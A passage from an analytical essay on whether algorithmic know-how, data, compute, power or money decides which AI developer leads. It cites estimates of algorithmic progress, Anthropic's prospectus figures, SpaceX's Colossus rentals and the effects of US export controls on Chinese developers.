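These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. MIRI, a research institute that works on risks from AI, fitted its trend to the models that used the least compute for their level. That shows how little compute a follower needs to reach an old level of capability, and it needs less if it can distil a stronger model. Ho and colleagues removed distilled models from their data to get closer to what better methods achieve by themselves. Epoch AI's guess, in the article on the least understood driver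 of progress, is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% chance that the truth is between 2 and 50. The article also reports the researcher Parker Whitfill's objection that the 2024 estimate wrongly treated all developers as equally efficient at any one time. Correcting this might make the rate up to nine times slower.

The table shows what each rate would mean for a developer with better know-how and a tenth of its rival's compute. The rate for Mertens and colleagues is their 7.5-fold gain spread over about 20 months, the time between the midpoints of their first and last periods.

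| Estimate | Yearly fall in the compute needed | Lead in know-how that makes up for ten times less compute |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3 times | 25 months |
| Mertens and colleagues | 3.4 times | 23 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 times | 15 months |
| Epoch AI's guess | 10 times | 12 months |
| MIRI | 16 to 60 times | 7 to 10 months |

Even the shortest of these is longer than the usual gap between the leading closed developers, which is weeks or a few months. A four-month lead in know-how would be equivalent to having 1.8 times the compute at Ho and colleagues' rate, and 3.9 times at MIRI's highest rate. We would expect a lead of that size to decide which of two companies with similar compute is ahead, but not to overcome a tenfold difference in compute. A breakthrough like reasoning training is the exception, because it delivers more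 than a year of ordinary progress at once.

### Do better algorithms need more compute?

The table assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found evidence against this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained many small language models and removed or replaced one improvement at a time, such as the optimizer (the rule for adjusting parameters) or the way the network keeps track of word order. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. The savings also overlapped, so the combined gain was 7.9 times, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the individual gains.

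They then compared two whole designs at different sizes. The Transformer, which underlies today's language models, began replacing an older network, the LSTM, in 2017. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly poor level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. If that trend continued up to the size of 2023's training runs, the gain would be several hundredfold.

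Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of 3,360 times at that scale since 2012:

| Improvement | Gain at 2023 scale | Does it grow with compute? |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early Transformer | 352 times | Yes |
| A better balance between model size and training data | 3.7 times | Yes |
| The other improvements together | 2.6 times | No |

At the scale of a small academic experiment, about 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain would be only about 20-fold. Developers with the most compute have therefore gained far more from the same published ideas than small developers have. This supports a stronger version of Bostrom's prediction, in which giving everyone the same algorithms could widen the gap between large and small developers.

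*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a formula for the extreme case, in which better algorithms help only if a developer has enough compute to use them. Let A be the quality of a developer's algorithms and T its training compute. The usual assumption is that capability equals A × T. In the extreme case, capability is the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T. Suppose one developer has A = 10 and T = 3, and its rival has A = 5 and T = 5. Under the usual assumption, the first developer leads by 30 to 25. In the extreme case it trails by 9 to 25, and improving its algorithms further would not help until it had more compute.

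Real training may not closely resemble this case. Gundlach and colleagues trained models with at most 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI points out that they extended the trend across about five orders of magnitude of compute. They may also have missed settings that would make large LSTMs work better. *Algorithmic progress in language models* allowed for gains that grow with compute but found their effect negligible. Mertens and colleagues found a slightly steeper slope in later periods, but the difference was not statistically significant. However, their data begin in late 2022, when the Transformer was already standard, so they exclude the switch to the Transformer, which produced most of Gundlach and colleagues' result.

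For the same reason, the 3,360-fold gain does not measure anyone's lead today. A developer's advantage depends on how much better its methods are than those its rivals use now, and no serious rival uses LSTMs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also suggests developers may have found methods suited to large runs because they were planning large runs. A developer with less compute might instead look for methods that work well at its scale.

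Large runs also help a developer discover which methods work. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* notes that some improvements that depend on compute help little in small tests, or even do harm. A researcher who worked on GPT-4.5's pretraining has described other ideas that look good in small tests but fail in large ones. A developer with little compute could therefore reject a valuable method it had invented, or use its only large run on a bad method.

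### Data as an advantage

Bostrom was less sure about data than about compute. He noted that some important data sets were private and others public, and that the value of owning data would depend on which kind mattered most at the time.

Much of what researchers call algorithmic progress may be progress in data. Beren Millidge argues this in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, citing the shift towards filtered and machine-written training text. Patel (2026) also doubts, in *The sample efficiency black hole*, that models have become much better at learning from a given amount of data, and thinks developers have mainly given them more varied and better data.

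Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* trained small models on different combinations of public training recipes and public text collections, with one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. Moving from the 2019 text to the 2025 text cut the compute needed by a factor of up to 12, while moving from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so a developer with a poor training recipe could still benefit from better text.

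These models used at most 10¹⁹ operations, and the result may not hold for large ones. A small model has limited capacity and needs the best text, but a large one can also learn from a lot of mediocre text. Strict filtering can even hurt a large model, because so little text remains that training has to repeat it many times. The result also depends on the test. The Pile, a varied collection that includes computer code, patents and medical papers, did worse than an older and much smaller set of web pages, probably because the benchmarks were mostly questions in ordinary English.

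Most of the collections were selected from the same public copy of the web. The 12-fold gain therefore came largely from knowing what to keep, a skill that others can copy as they copy an algorithm. The gain does not measure how much a developer benefits from data that nobody else has. Mertens and colleagues cannot measure that benefit either, because their measure of a developer's know-how combines exclusive data with everything else the developer does well.

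Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions of dollars on data, including practice environments for reinforcement learning, and that one supplier, Surge AI, had revenue of more than $1 billion. The developers would be unlikely to spend this much on something of little value. But a supplier can sell similar work to several developers, so each may need to buy it to keep up but gain no lead by doing so.

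Researchers disagree about what made these environments better. According to *Rethinking the Data Moat*, from the investment newsletter MBI Deep Dives, Patel believes that data from human experts was critical. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks the environments improved mostly because developers learned which ones to build. If Patel is right, a follower with enough money can buy much of what it lacks, but if Greenblatt is right, it also has to learn which tasks improve a model, which takes spare compute.

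## Do chips, power and data centres decide who leads?

A developer that runs short of compute may have to wait months for more. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue and usage grew at an annualised rate of 80-fold. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had planned for tenfold growth. Anthropic had to ration its service. One measure made work at busy hours use up more of a subscriber's allowance, according to Alderson's *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab* (2026).

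Anthropic links its recent results to computing capacity it bought 12 to 18 months in advance, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Much of the capacity it was using that spring therefore reflected its forecasts from late 2024 or early 2025, when it was a far smaller company.

### From chip to usable compute

A company that designs its own AI chips depends less on Nvidia, but it still competes for the same factories and memory. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the most advanced AI chips designed by Nvidia, Google and Amazon. Processing a wafer of chips takes roughly three months, and new factories take years. TSMC started building its first plant in Arizona in 2021 and began volume production there in late 2024. The processors also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor to supply data fast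 enough to keep it busy. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of this memory, and a shortage of it delays finished chips.

The chips also need a building with power and cooling. A data centre draws about twice the rated power of the chips inside it, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. A new grid connection can take years, and Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus of delays from permits, lawsuits and supply problems, as UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026) reports. In June 2026 the US energy regulator ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*.

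Many developers plan to generate their own power instead. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 gigawatts of proposed gas plants dedicated to data centres. The project is critical of the build-out, and the proposed plants may not all be built, but a figure this large suggests that developers do not expect the grid to keep up with demand.

Construction can be quick. The company that is now SpaceXAI says it built the first Colossus data centre in 122 days in 2024, but it used an existing factory building, so that figure is a poor guide to how long a new site takes. Once the chips arrive, Epoch AI assumes it takes weeks or months to get them working. Engineers then have to make tens of thousands of them work as a single machine. The chips constantly exchange results during training, so one slow or broken chip can hold up the rest.

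These stages overlap, so the slowest largely determines when new compute becomes available. Anthropic's contracts show roughly how long the total wait is. By May 2026 it had an agreement with Google and the chip company Broadcom for five gigawatts, none of which would start operating before 2027. It has also reserved capacity that will become available between 2028 and 2031.

When a large site opens, its owner's capacity can jump. SpaceX had 1.7 gigawatts at the end of September 2026 and expected nearly 2.2 a month later, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres*. By late November it had not confirmed reaching that target. Musk said he would be surprised if SpaceX had less than 13 gigawatts by the end of 2027. He named power, cooling and electrical equipment as the constraints.

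A developer that needs computing power quickly can rent a data centre that is already running. In May 2026 Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, and expected full access within a month.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives the latest worldwide estimates, which are for the end of 2025 and cover chips sold in recent years.

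| Owner | Share of AI compute | Approximate H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 25% | 5 million |
| Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together | 46% | 9 million |
| Chinese companies together | Just over 5% | 1 million |
| Everyone else | 24% | 5 million |

(Google's share and total imply that the world had about 20 million H100-equivalents, and the other totals follow from that.)

Ownership of AI compute is becoming more concentrated. The five American companies in the first two rows held 63% of the world's total at the start of 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. About three quarters of Google's share comes from its own TPU chips, while the other four rely mostly on Nvidia.

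Compute ownership is a poor guide to who has the best models. Microsoft and Amazon own a great deal of compute, but Epoch AI considers their AI laboratories much less advanced than those of Google and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic, which shared first place on the ECI in October, own almost none of the chips they use. Google DeepMind shares Google's five million chips with advertising, search and outside customers, in proportions Google does not disclose.

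Several developers therefore run their models on a competitor's machines. The table draws on Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, which lists the company's suppliers in May 2026, and on later filings. The minimum payments to the three cloud companies come from Sean (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*.

| Customer | Owner | Capacity | Payment |
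|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Google | 5 gigawatts, starting in 2027 | At least $121.3 billion |
| Anthropic | Amazon | Up to 5 gigawatts, nearly 1 of it by the end of 2026 | At least $110.0 billion |
| Anthropic | Microsoft | Not stated | At least $44.9 billion |
| Anthropic | SpaceX | Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 |
| Google | SpaceX | Not stated | $920 million a month, October 2026 to June 2029 |

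The SpaceX figure for Anthropic is a maximum and the others are minimums, so the table does not show which supplier matters most. It does show that the market is tight, since even Google, which owned a quarter of the world's AI compute, agreed to rent more from SpaceX.

Renting from rivals is risky. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Anthropic computing power, resell its models and compete with it, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* points out. Anthropic has written software that spreads its work across Amazon's, Google's, Nvidia's and AMD's chips, which makes it easier to replace any one supplier. It also plans to lease capacity more directly, in data centres where other companies provide the land, power and staff.

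The contracts with SpaceX are the easiest to lose. Their fixed terms end in January and March 2027, and after that either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. Musk has also claimed a right to take the compute back if Anthropic's AI harms humanity. The programmer Simon Willison presumes that Musk would decide what counts as harm, and calls this a new supply risk for Anthropic (*Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, 2026). Anthropic expected full delivery in December, when it would pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month. That is more than its entire compute bill in the second quarter, which averaged $1.9 billion a month. Anthropic could lose that capacity with 90 days' notice and need more than a year to replace it.

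### Experiments, training runs and customers

A developer has to divide its compute between finding better methods, training the models it will release and serving its users. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent $5 billion on research and training, most of it on experiments, and another $2 billion on running models.

Tom's Hardware makes a newer estimate from Anthropic's prospectus. The accounts do not fully separate the cost of serving users from other costs, so it calculates the most that serving users could have cost and the least that could have been left for everything else.

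| | Total compute bill | Serving users | Research, training and internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $7 billion | $2 billion (29%) | $5 billion (71%) |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | $2.33 billion | At most $1.13 billion (49%) | At least $1.20 billion (51%) |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.95 billion | At most $3.02 billion (34%) | At least $5.93 billion (66%) |

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic put two thirds of its compute into research, training and internal use, even though it could not meet customer demand. It spent more on these in six months than OpenAI spent on research and training in all of 2024. Internal use includes Claude's work for Anthropic's staff, so part of the difference may come from Claude writing Anthropic's software.

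Anthropic does not publish how much goes to final training runs. If the proportions resemble OpenAI's in 2024, experiments take the larger part.

### The largest data centre and a model in the middle

In September 2026 SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 was the largest operating AI data centre in the world. The company's Grok 4.7 scored 46 on Artificial Analysis's general index, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58. The size of that gap is uncertain, because Opus's score comes from version 5 of the index and Grok's may come from an earlier one, but there is little doubt that Anthropic was ahead. In November Mike Nicolls, the president of SpaceX's AI division, told employees that they were falling behind Anthropic, according to a New York Times report summarised in IBTimes UK's *Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them*.

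The simplest explanation for Grok trailing Opus 5.5 is timing. A data centre can improve only models trained after it opens. Grok 4.5 was trained on tens of thousands of chips, a small part of what Colossus 2 held by November. Grok 5 should be the first model to show what the site can do. It was already training there in May, according to a passage of SpaceX's prospectus quoted by Willison (2026). If Grok 5 soon passes Opus 5.5, as Musk predicted, timing will look like a large part of the explanation. But six months of training without a release already makes timing less convincing as the full explanation.

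SpaceXAI also left many of its chips idle or rented them out. In 2025 the company reportedly used less than half of the first Colossus. The prospectus describes the rental to Anthropic as a way to make money from unused capacity, according to Tesla Mag's *SpaceX loue 325 000 GPU à Anthropic pour 1,25 milliard par mois*. The first agreement covered about 325,000 chips for $1.25 billion a month. Anthropic's payments were due to reach two and a half times that amount by the end of the year, so it had probably rented a good deal more of SpaceX's compute by then.

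The idle chips may be a sign of weak engineering. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble with delays and mismatched chips when it tried to link Colossus 1 to its other sites. *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* (Tom's Hardware) says the site was better suited to serving customers than to training Grok because it mixed chip types. This is plausible, because chips that train a model together have to wait for the slowest, while different groups of chips can serve different customers independently. Musk himself says he was willing to lease out Colossus 1 because training had already moved to Colossus 2.

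Mixed chips cannot fully explain the rentals, however, because SpaceX designed Colossus 2 around a single generation of Nvidia chips and rents out part of that site too. Alderson thinks three reasons probably all played a part: SpaceX wanted revenue before it sold shares to the public, compute was scarce, and the company is unusually good at building data centres. The third reason would make SpaceXAI a specialist in one component, with more to gain from selling it than from using it.

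Musk seems to have reached a similar view, at least for a while. In August he renamed a group chat of several hundred engineers "Sell compute because we can't compete". He told them that revenue per chip mattered more than benchmark scores and that they could be fired for wasting chips. The name was temporary and may have been meant to provoke. But the rentals make commercial sense. Anthropic earned about two dollars for every dollar it spent on compute in the second quarter, and an analyst at Morningstar thought SpaceX was making much more from rentals than from Grok.

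So owning the largest data centre does not make a company the frontrunner. The case is much weaker evidence about whether a developer would lead if it put the most compute into research and training, because SpaceXAI has probably not done so. A lack of know-how looks like a more serious weakness than a lack of time, since a company short only of time would have had good reason to keep its chips. Musk can still change course. Once the fixed terms end, SpaceX would need only 90 days to take back the compute it rents to Anthropic, much less time than a competitor would need to build the same amount.

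### What export controls have done to Chinese developers

The United States has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022. Nvidia designed weaker chips to stay within the limits, first the H800 and later the H20, but the US government tightened the rules to restrict each of them too. By April 2026 Nvidia was preparing to sell China the more advanced H200. The controls are the closest thing to a test of how scarce compute affects capable developers, although these changes make the effects harder to interpret.

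Chinese companies together owned about a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly what Colossus 2 alone held in November 2026. Their share of the world's AI compute has fallen over time. Epoch AI leaves out smuggled chips and the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad, so the true figure is higher. It cites an estimate that smugglers brought in more than 100,000 Nvidia chips in 2024. That many chips would matter a good deal to a single developer, but Chinese companies would need millions to close the gap with the American companies.

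Chinese developers have said that the chip shortage holds them back. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told 36Kr in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In its technical report on V3.2 (2025), DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower knowledge of the world to a smaller training run. Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers took up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote a huge amount to research on the next generation. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at 20% or less. Developers may exaggerate a shortage to excuse their results, but Lin's complaint is consistent with the American accounts, in which research takes the larger share of compute.

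Critics of the controls can point out that Chinese models are close to the leaders despite them. The strongest open-weight models, most of them Chinese, trail the leaders by three to eight months, depending on how the gap is measured. At the measured rates of progress in know-how, a tenfold disadvantage in compute should put a developer 7 to 25 months behind. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 in October, the same as Grok 4.7 if both scores come from the same version of the index.

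The lag may be short because compute matters less than American officials assumed. Copying and distillation may also save followers compute, which would help them keep up but not overtake. Public benchmarks may overstate followers' abilities. And an individual Chinese developer's compute disadvantage may be smaller than the gap between the national totals, since the American total includes enormous numbers of chips used to recommend videos and place advertisements.

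The effects of the controls are also delayed, because chips bought earlier stay usable for years. DeepSeek trained V3, the basis of R1, on 2,048 H800 chips, which Nvidia could sell to China until October 2023. DeepSeek's success in January 2025 was therefore weak evidence about what happens when a developer cannot buy good chips at all. Nobody can observe how the same companies would have done without any controls, and the controls might account for all of a four-month lag.

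The export controls have given Chinese companies a strong reason to buy from Huawei, which in 2025 overtook Nvidia as the main source of new AI compute in China. Epoch AI bases that comparison on the chips' rated speed, which may overstate how well Huawei's chips perform in practice. Opponents argue that the controls are building up a competitor to Nvidia. But China's share of the world's compute has fallen, so domestic chips have not yet made up for the missing imports.

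China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States and adds capacity faster, so it can make do with less efficient chips. But spare power doesn't help developers who lack chips, and a shortage of chips currently limits China more than a shortage of power does. In the United States, a shortage of power is increasingly limiting developers. If Huawei made more chips or the United States allowed large sales to China, China could probably put the new chips to work sooner than American companies that are waiting for a grid connection.

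In *AI and International Security*, OpenAI researchers Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) list as open questions whether computing capability will become a decisive resource for national power, and how far the compute available for running models, rather than training them, will shape a country's growth and military strength. The second question matters more since the arrival of reasoning models, which can solve harder problems when given more compute. If compute for running models does shape national strength, a country could match the best American model and still be much weaker because it could run only a few copies.

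### Hardware and existing power

Bostrom expects that if hardware turns out to be the main factor, influence over a world with advanced AI will follow existing wealth and power. Unlike a breakthrough in algorithms, computing power is widely owned, easy to buy and, to some extent, controllable by governments. Hardware being the main factor would therefore suit anyone who would rather have existing governments, elites and ordinary people share control of AI in proportion to their present wealth and power than leave it to whichever laboratory got lucky.

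He thought it unclear whether openness about AI research would bring this about. Shared algorithms make hardware more important, which favours the rich and powerful, but they also help small groups. Which effect is stronger depends on whether hardware or software is the bottleneck, and in 2016 he thought nobody could tell.

Ten years later, his description of hardware needs some changes. Five American companies own 71% of AI compute, so it isn't widespread, though its owners were already wealthy. Money can buy compute, but getting it takes a year or more unless an owner is willing to rent it out. OpenAI and Anthropic reached the front without owning many chips because investors and cloud companies backed their know-how. They now depend on some of the world's largest companies for the money and compute to stay there, so those companies have some of the influence even when a newer company has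 the best model.

Bostrom was right that governments can control hardware more easily than ideas. American officials could stop Nvidia from selling its best chips to DeepSeek, but DeepSeek still worked out how to build a reasoning model.

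## Does money decide who leads?

DeepSeek's founder said money had never been his company's problem. American developers need far larger sums. Google and Meta can pay for AI with profits from older businesses, mainly advertising, while OpenAI and Anthropic have no older business and depend on investors and customers.

A self-funded company can keep an unprofitable AI project going as long as its other products earn enough and its managers want to continue. Anthropic warns in its prospectus, the document a company publishes before selling shares to the public, that many of its rivals for compute have "significantly greater financial resources". Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that many also own data centres and design or make their own chips.

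The two groups have become more alike as costs have risen. Meta is trying to raise up to $95 billion by selling new shares, its largest such sale, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026). Anthropic covered about 96% of its operating costs from sales in the first nine months of 2026.

### Revenue, losses and new money

Anthropic's accounts became public on 26 October 2026, when it filed the prospectus for its Nasdaq listing. OpenAI has put off its listing until 2027, so most of its figures come from people who heard them privately. American rules require audited annual accounts in a prospectus, but figures for part of a year are usually unaudited.

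| Figure | Amount | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue, 2025 | $4.6 billion | Annual accounts, audited |
| Anthropic's revenue, July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | Regulatory filing, probably unaudited |
| Anthropic's operating loss, July to September 2026 | $0.6 billion | Regulatory filing, probably unaudited |
| Anthropic's run rate, May 2026 | Over $47 billion | Company statement |
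| Anthropic's proceeds from its listing, November 2026 | $79.4 billion | Press reports on the day |
| OpenAI's revenue, July to September 2026 | $10 billion | Unnamed source |
| OpenAI's adjusted operating loss, July to September 2026 | $10.9 billion | Press report of a call with investors |
| OpenAI's run rate, end of September 2026 | About $50 billion | Press report of a call with investors |
| OpenAI's current funding round | $11 billion so far | Press report |

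A run rate is a company's recent revenue scaled up to a full year, so it can be misleading if the recent period was unusual. Anthropic's run rate for May is consistent with its revenue from April to June, which was $11.56 billion, or about $46 billion a year.

OpenAI's run rate is less certain. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, reports that the $50 billion figure was $20 billion lower than what OpenAI had told investors a month earlier. The lower figure is more believable, because revenue of $10 billion a quarter is $40 billion a year, and if sales grew steadily by 50% over the quarter, the annual rate would have been about $49 billion by the quarter's end.

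Anthropic's quarterly revenue was $7 billion higher than OpenAI's, but the companies have calculated revenue differently, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter*. When Anthropic sells through a cloud company, it contracts directly with the customer and pays the cloud company a fee. It may therefore count the full price as revenue, whereas a developer that let the cloud company do the selling would count only its own share.

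Anthropic's net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026 is also a poor guide to its business. About $72 billion of it was an accounting charge. Investors had lent the company money that they could convert into shares, and as the shares rose in value, Anthropic had to record the debt at a higher value too. The operating loss, which excludes this charge, was $0.7 billion.

### From a better model to more compute

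Money could turn a lead in one market into an overall lead through the following loop. A developer makes the best model for a task customers will pay for, such as coding. After covering the cost of serving those customers, it spends part of the remaining revenue on more compute. It uses the compute for experiments and a larger training run, which produce a model better at many tasks. That model attracts more customers, and the loop repeats.

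Tom's Hardware estimates that serving users cost Anthropic at most $3 billion in the first half of 2026, when its revenue was $16.3 billion. That left at least 81 cents of each dollar of sales for research, staff and everything else. This money may not produce a better model, however. Anthropic warns investors that "there is no guarantee that any given training run will succeed". A developer can also choose to delay training. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that Anthropic did so with a powerful new model because of security concerns.

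Even if every step works, the lead doesn't have to grow. At the average slope that Mertens and colleagues found, a developer with twice its rival's compute and the same know-how would score 56% on a test where the rival scores 50%. Whether that lead then grows depends on how strongly customers respond to it. The invented example below assumes that both companies spend the same share of revenue on compute, and that each round uses a harder test on which the rival scores 50%.

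| Revenue advantage that the first lead brings | Lead in round 1 | Lead in round 2 | Lead in round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times the rival's revenue | 5.9 points | 9.3 points | 14.5 points |
| 2 times | 5.9 points | 5.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 1.5 times | 5.9 points | 3.5 points | 2.0 points |

The lead grows only if having twice its rival's compute brings the leader more than twice its rival's revenue. Otherwise the lead stays the same or shrinks, although the leader still earns more than its rival in every round. Investors can also break the loop between compute and revenue by giving the rival money that it did not earn from customers.

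### How Anthropic paid for its compute

Anthropic's run rate grew from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to over $47 billion by May 2026. Head Topics' *Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in record IPO* reports that much of the revenue comes from customers who use its models for coding, but gives no percentage. According to prospectus figures in IT之家's *Anthropic 招股书披露生态打法*, the top 5% of Claude Code business customers by spending pay about 20 times as much a month as an ordinary business customer that doesn't use it. This comparison exaggerates the coding tool's effect because it sets the biggest spenders in one group against typical customers in the other.

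The next table shows when sales began to cover the cost of compute.

| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to June 2025 | $1.2 billion | $2.3 billion | 201% |
| January to June 2026 | $16.3 billion | $8.9 billion | 55% |
| July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | About $10 billion | 59% |

Customers could not have paid for the first turn of the loop. Around the end of 2024, Anthropic ordered much of the compute it used in spring 2026. Its revenue for 2024 was only $386 million, and it made an operating loss of almost $3 billion, which investors covered. Its operating losses from 2023 to June 2026 add up to about $12.3 billion, based on the figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*.

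By the middle of 2026, Anthropic was no longer short of money. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points out that it had raised $141 billion since its founding and still had $131 billion. Yet it had rationed its service that spring. A company can have far more money than it can turn into working chips in the time available.

A company can get some compute sooner by paying more. In the third quarter, Anthropic secured $5 billion of capacity through short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than its multiyear contracts. Anthropic gives this as a main reason for its return to an operating loss that quarter, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*. The self-funded companies that own their data centres can avoid some of this premium, though even Google rents from SpaceX.

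### Why a company with $131 billion raised more

Anthropic needs the new money to pay for compute it has promised to buy. By 10 November it had $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, of which $70.7 billion was due by the end of September 2027 (Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026)). About half of the total is due by the end of 2030, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. That implies payments averaging roughly $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030. Anthropic's revenue was running at $68 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, so it would have to grow by about 70% to cover those payments alone, excluding staff costs.

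Anthropic could get out of some contracts, such as the one with SpaceX. But 24 часа's *Anthropic подаде документи за излизане на борсата* reports that about 80% of the $518 billion in ten-year commitments counted by Reuters was under contracts that Anthropic cannot cancel or must pay for whether or not it uses the capacity.

Anthropic's listing in November raised about $79.4 billion for the company itself. The shares rose more than 34% on their first day, valuing the company at around $2 trillion (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). Anthropic had also arranged to sell $26 billion of shares privately to business partners, including Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Broadcom. It will spend some of that money on chips and data centres from the same companies.

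Revenue pays a developer's bills and persuades investors to fund compute that current sales could not support. The second effect can be larger, but it depends on investors' confidence. Their estimates of Anthropic's value fell from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion in one week of October, during a worldwide fall in technology shares.

### Did coding revenue raise Anthropic's general standing?

Anthropic's general standing rose after its revenue rose. No Anthropic model held first place on Epoch AI's general index between August 2025 and late May 2026. In May the company rented Colossus 1 from SpaceX. By late October Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place on the index with GPT-6 Astra, and in November Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis's index.

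The same facts count against the reverse explanation, that Anthropic won the coding market because its models were better in general. Anthropic would then have led in general capability before or while its coding business grew, but its run rate reached $47 billion while OpenAI and Google were taking turns at the top of the general index. Its models were relatively good at software well before that. Josh You's account of GPT-4.5 suggests that OpenAI already considered an older, smaller Claude model better at coding.

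A third explanation is harder to rule out. Anthropic may have been getting better at training models of every kind, and coding customers noticed first. In that case, its know-how raised both its revenue and its general standing, and the revenue contributed little to the new models. Claude's old weakness in mathematics had nearly disappeared in Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, three months before the SpaceX agreement. So some of the general improvement came before the compute that the coding boom helped pay for.

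OpenAI also fits the loop poorly. It reported much less revenue than Anthropic in the third quarter and lost far more money, but its best model was level with Anthropic's on the general index in October. Investors' money seems to have been as useful as customers' money, at least over a year or two.

Better evidence would come from a change in a developer's income or compute that had nothing to do with the quality of its models. For instance, if SpaceX cancelled its contracts with Anthropic in 2027, Anthropic would lose a lot of compute at short notice. If Anthropic's next models then fell behind in every field, that would suggest compute had caused its earlier rise, whereas if they stayed level with OpenAI's, that would suggest know-how mattered more. It would also help to compare the dates when large blocks of compute arrived with the dates when general scores rose, but developers publish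 too little about their training runs for outsiders to do this.

### Customers respond quickly, in both directions

Revenue figures from the third quarter of 2026 give some support to the last step of the loop, in which a better model brings in more revenue. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 47%, after more than 140% in the quarter before, while OpenAI's grew by nearly 50%. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slowdown to its models being less good in practice for a time. He says that users disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, and that GPT-6 Astra was impressive.

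Model quality is probably only part of the explanation. OpenAI only began releasing Astra in September, so the model can hardly account for a whole quarter. OpenAI also cut its prices and put more effort into agents that automate work, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI’s third-quarter revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*. Anthropic had another difficulty that summer, when the authorities ordered it to block foreign nationals from its best models. The company could comply in time only by switching those models off for everyone, according to a software executive quoted in ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*. He said teams that had planned for losing a supplier barely noticed.

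Muppidi and Hirsch point out in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business* that many of Anthropic's customers have no long-term contract and can leave whenever they like. Its five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so losing a few of them would hurt. Easy switching makes the loop stronger but less stable, because a developer with a better model can win customers quickly and then lose them to the next developer with a better one.

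Other evidence suggests that customers switch less readily than this. By September 2026, Anthropic's customers from a year earlier were together spending about nine times as much with it, by the company's own calculation, which accounts for those who had cut back or left. But in a fast-growing market, total spending could rise ninefold even if many customers left, and those who stayed could also be spending more with a rival. In a survey of 500 American executives by the software company Zapier, 47% expected their business to stop functioning properly if their main AI supplier shut off its service. However, losing a supplier overnight is much harder than switching over several months, so the survey does not measure how many customers a better rival could win.

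Anthropic is trying to make it harder for its customers to switch to another supplier. More than half of those that spend at least $100,000 a year now use both its developer platform and its own applications, up from about 30% at the end of 2025. Anthropic also sends engineers to help companies build Claude into their existing systems, which leaves those companies with more to redo if they switch.

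### Does serving more users produce a better model?

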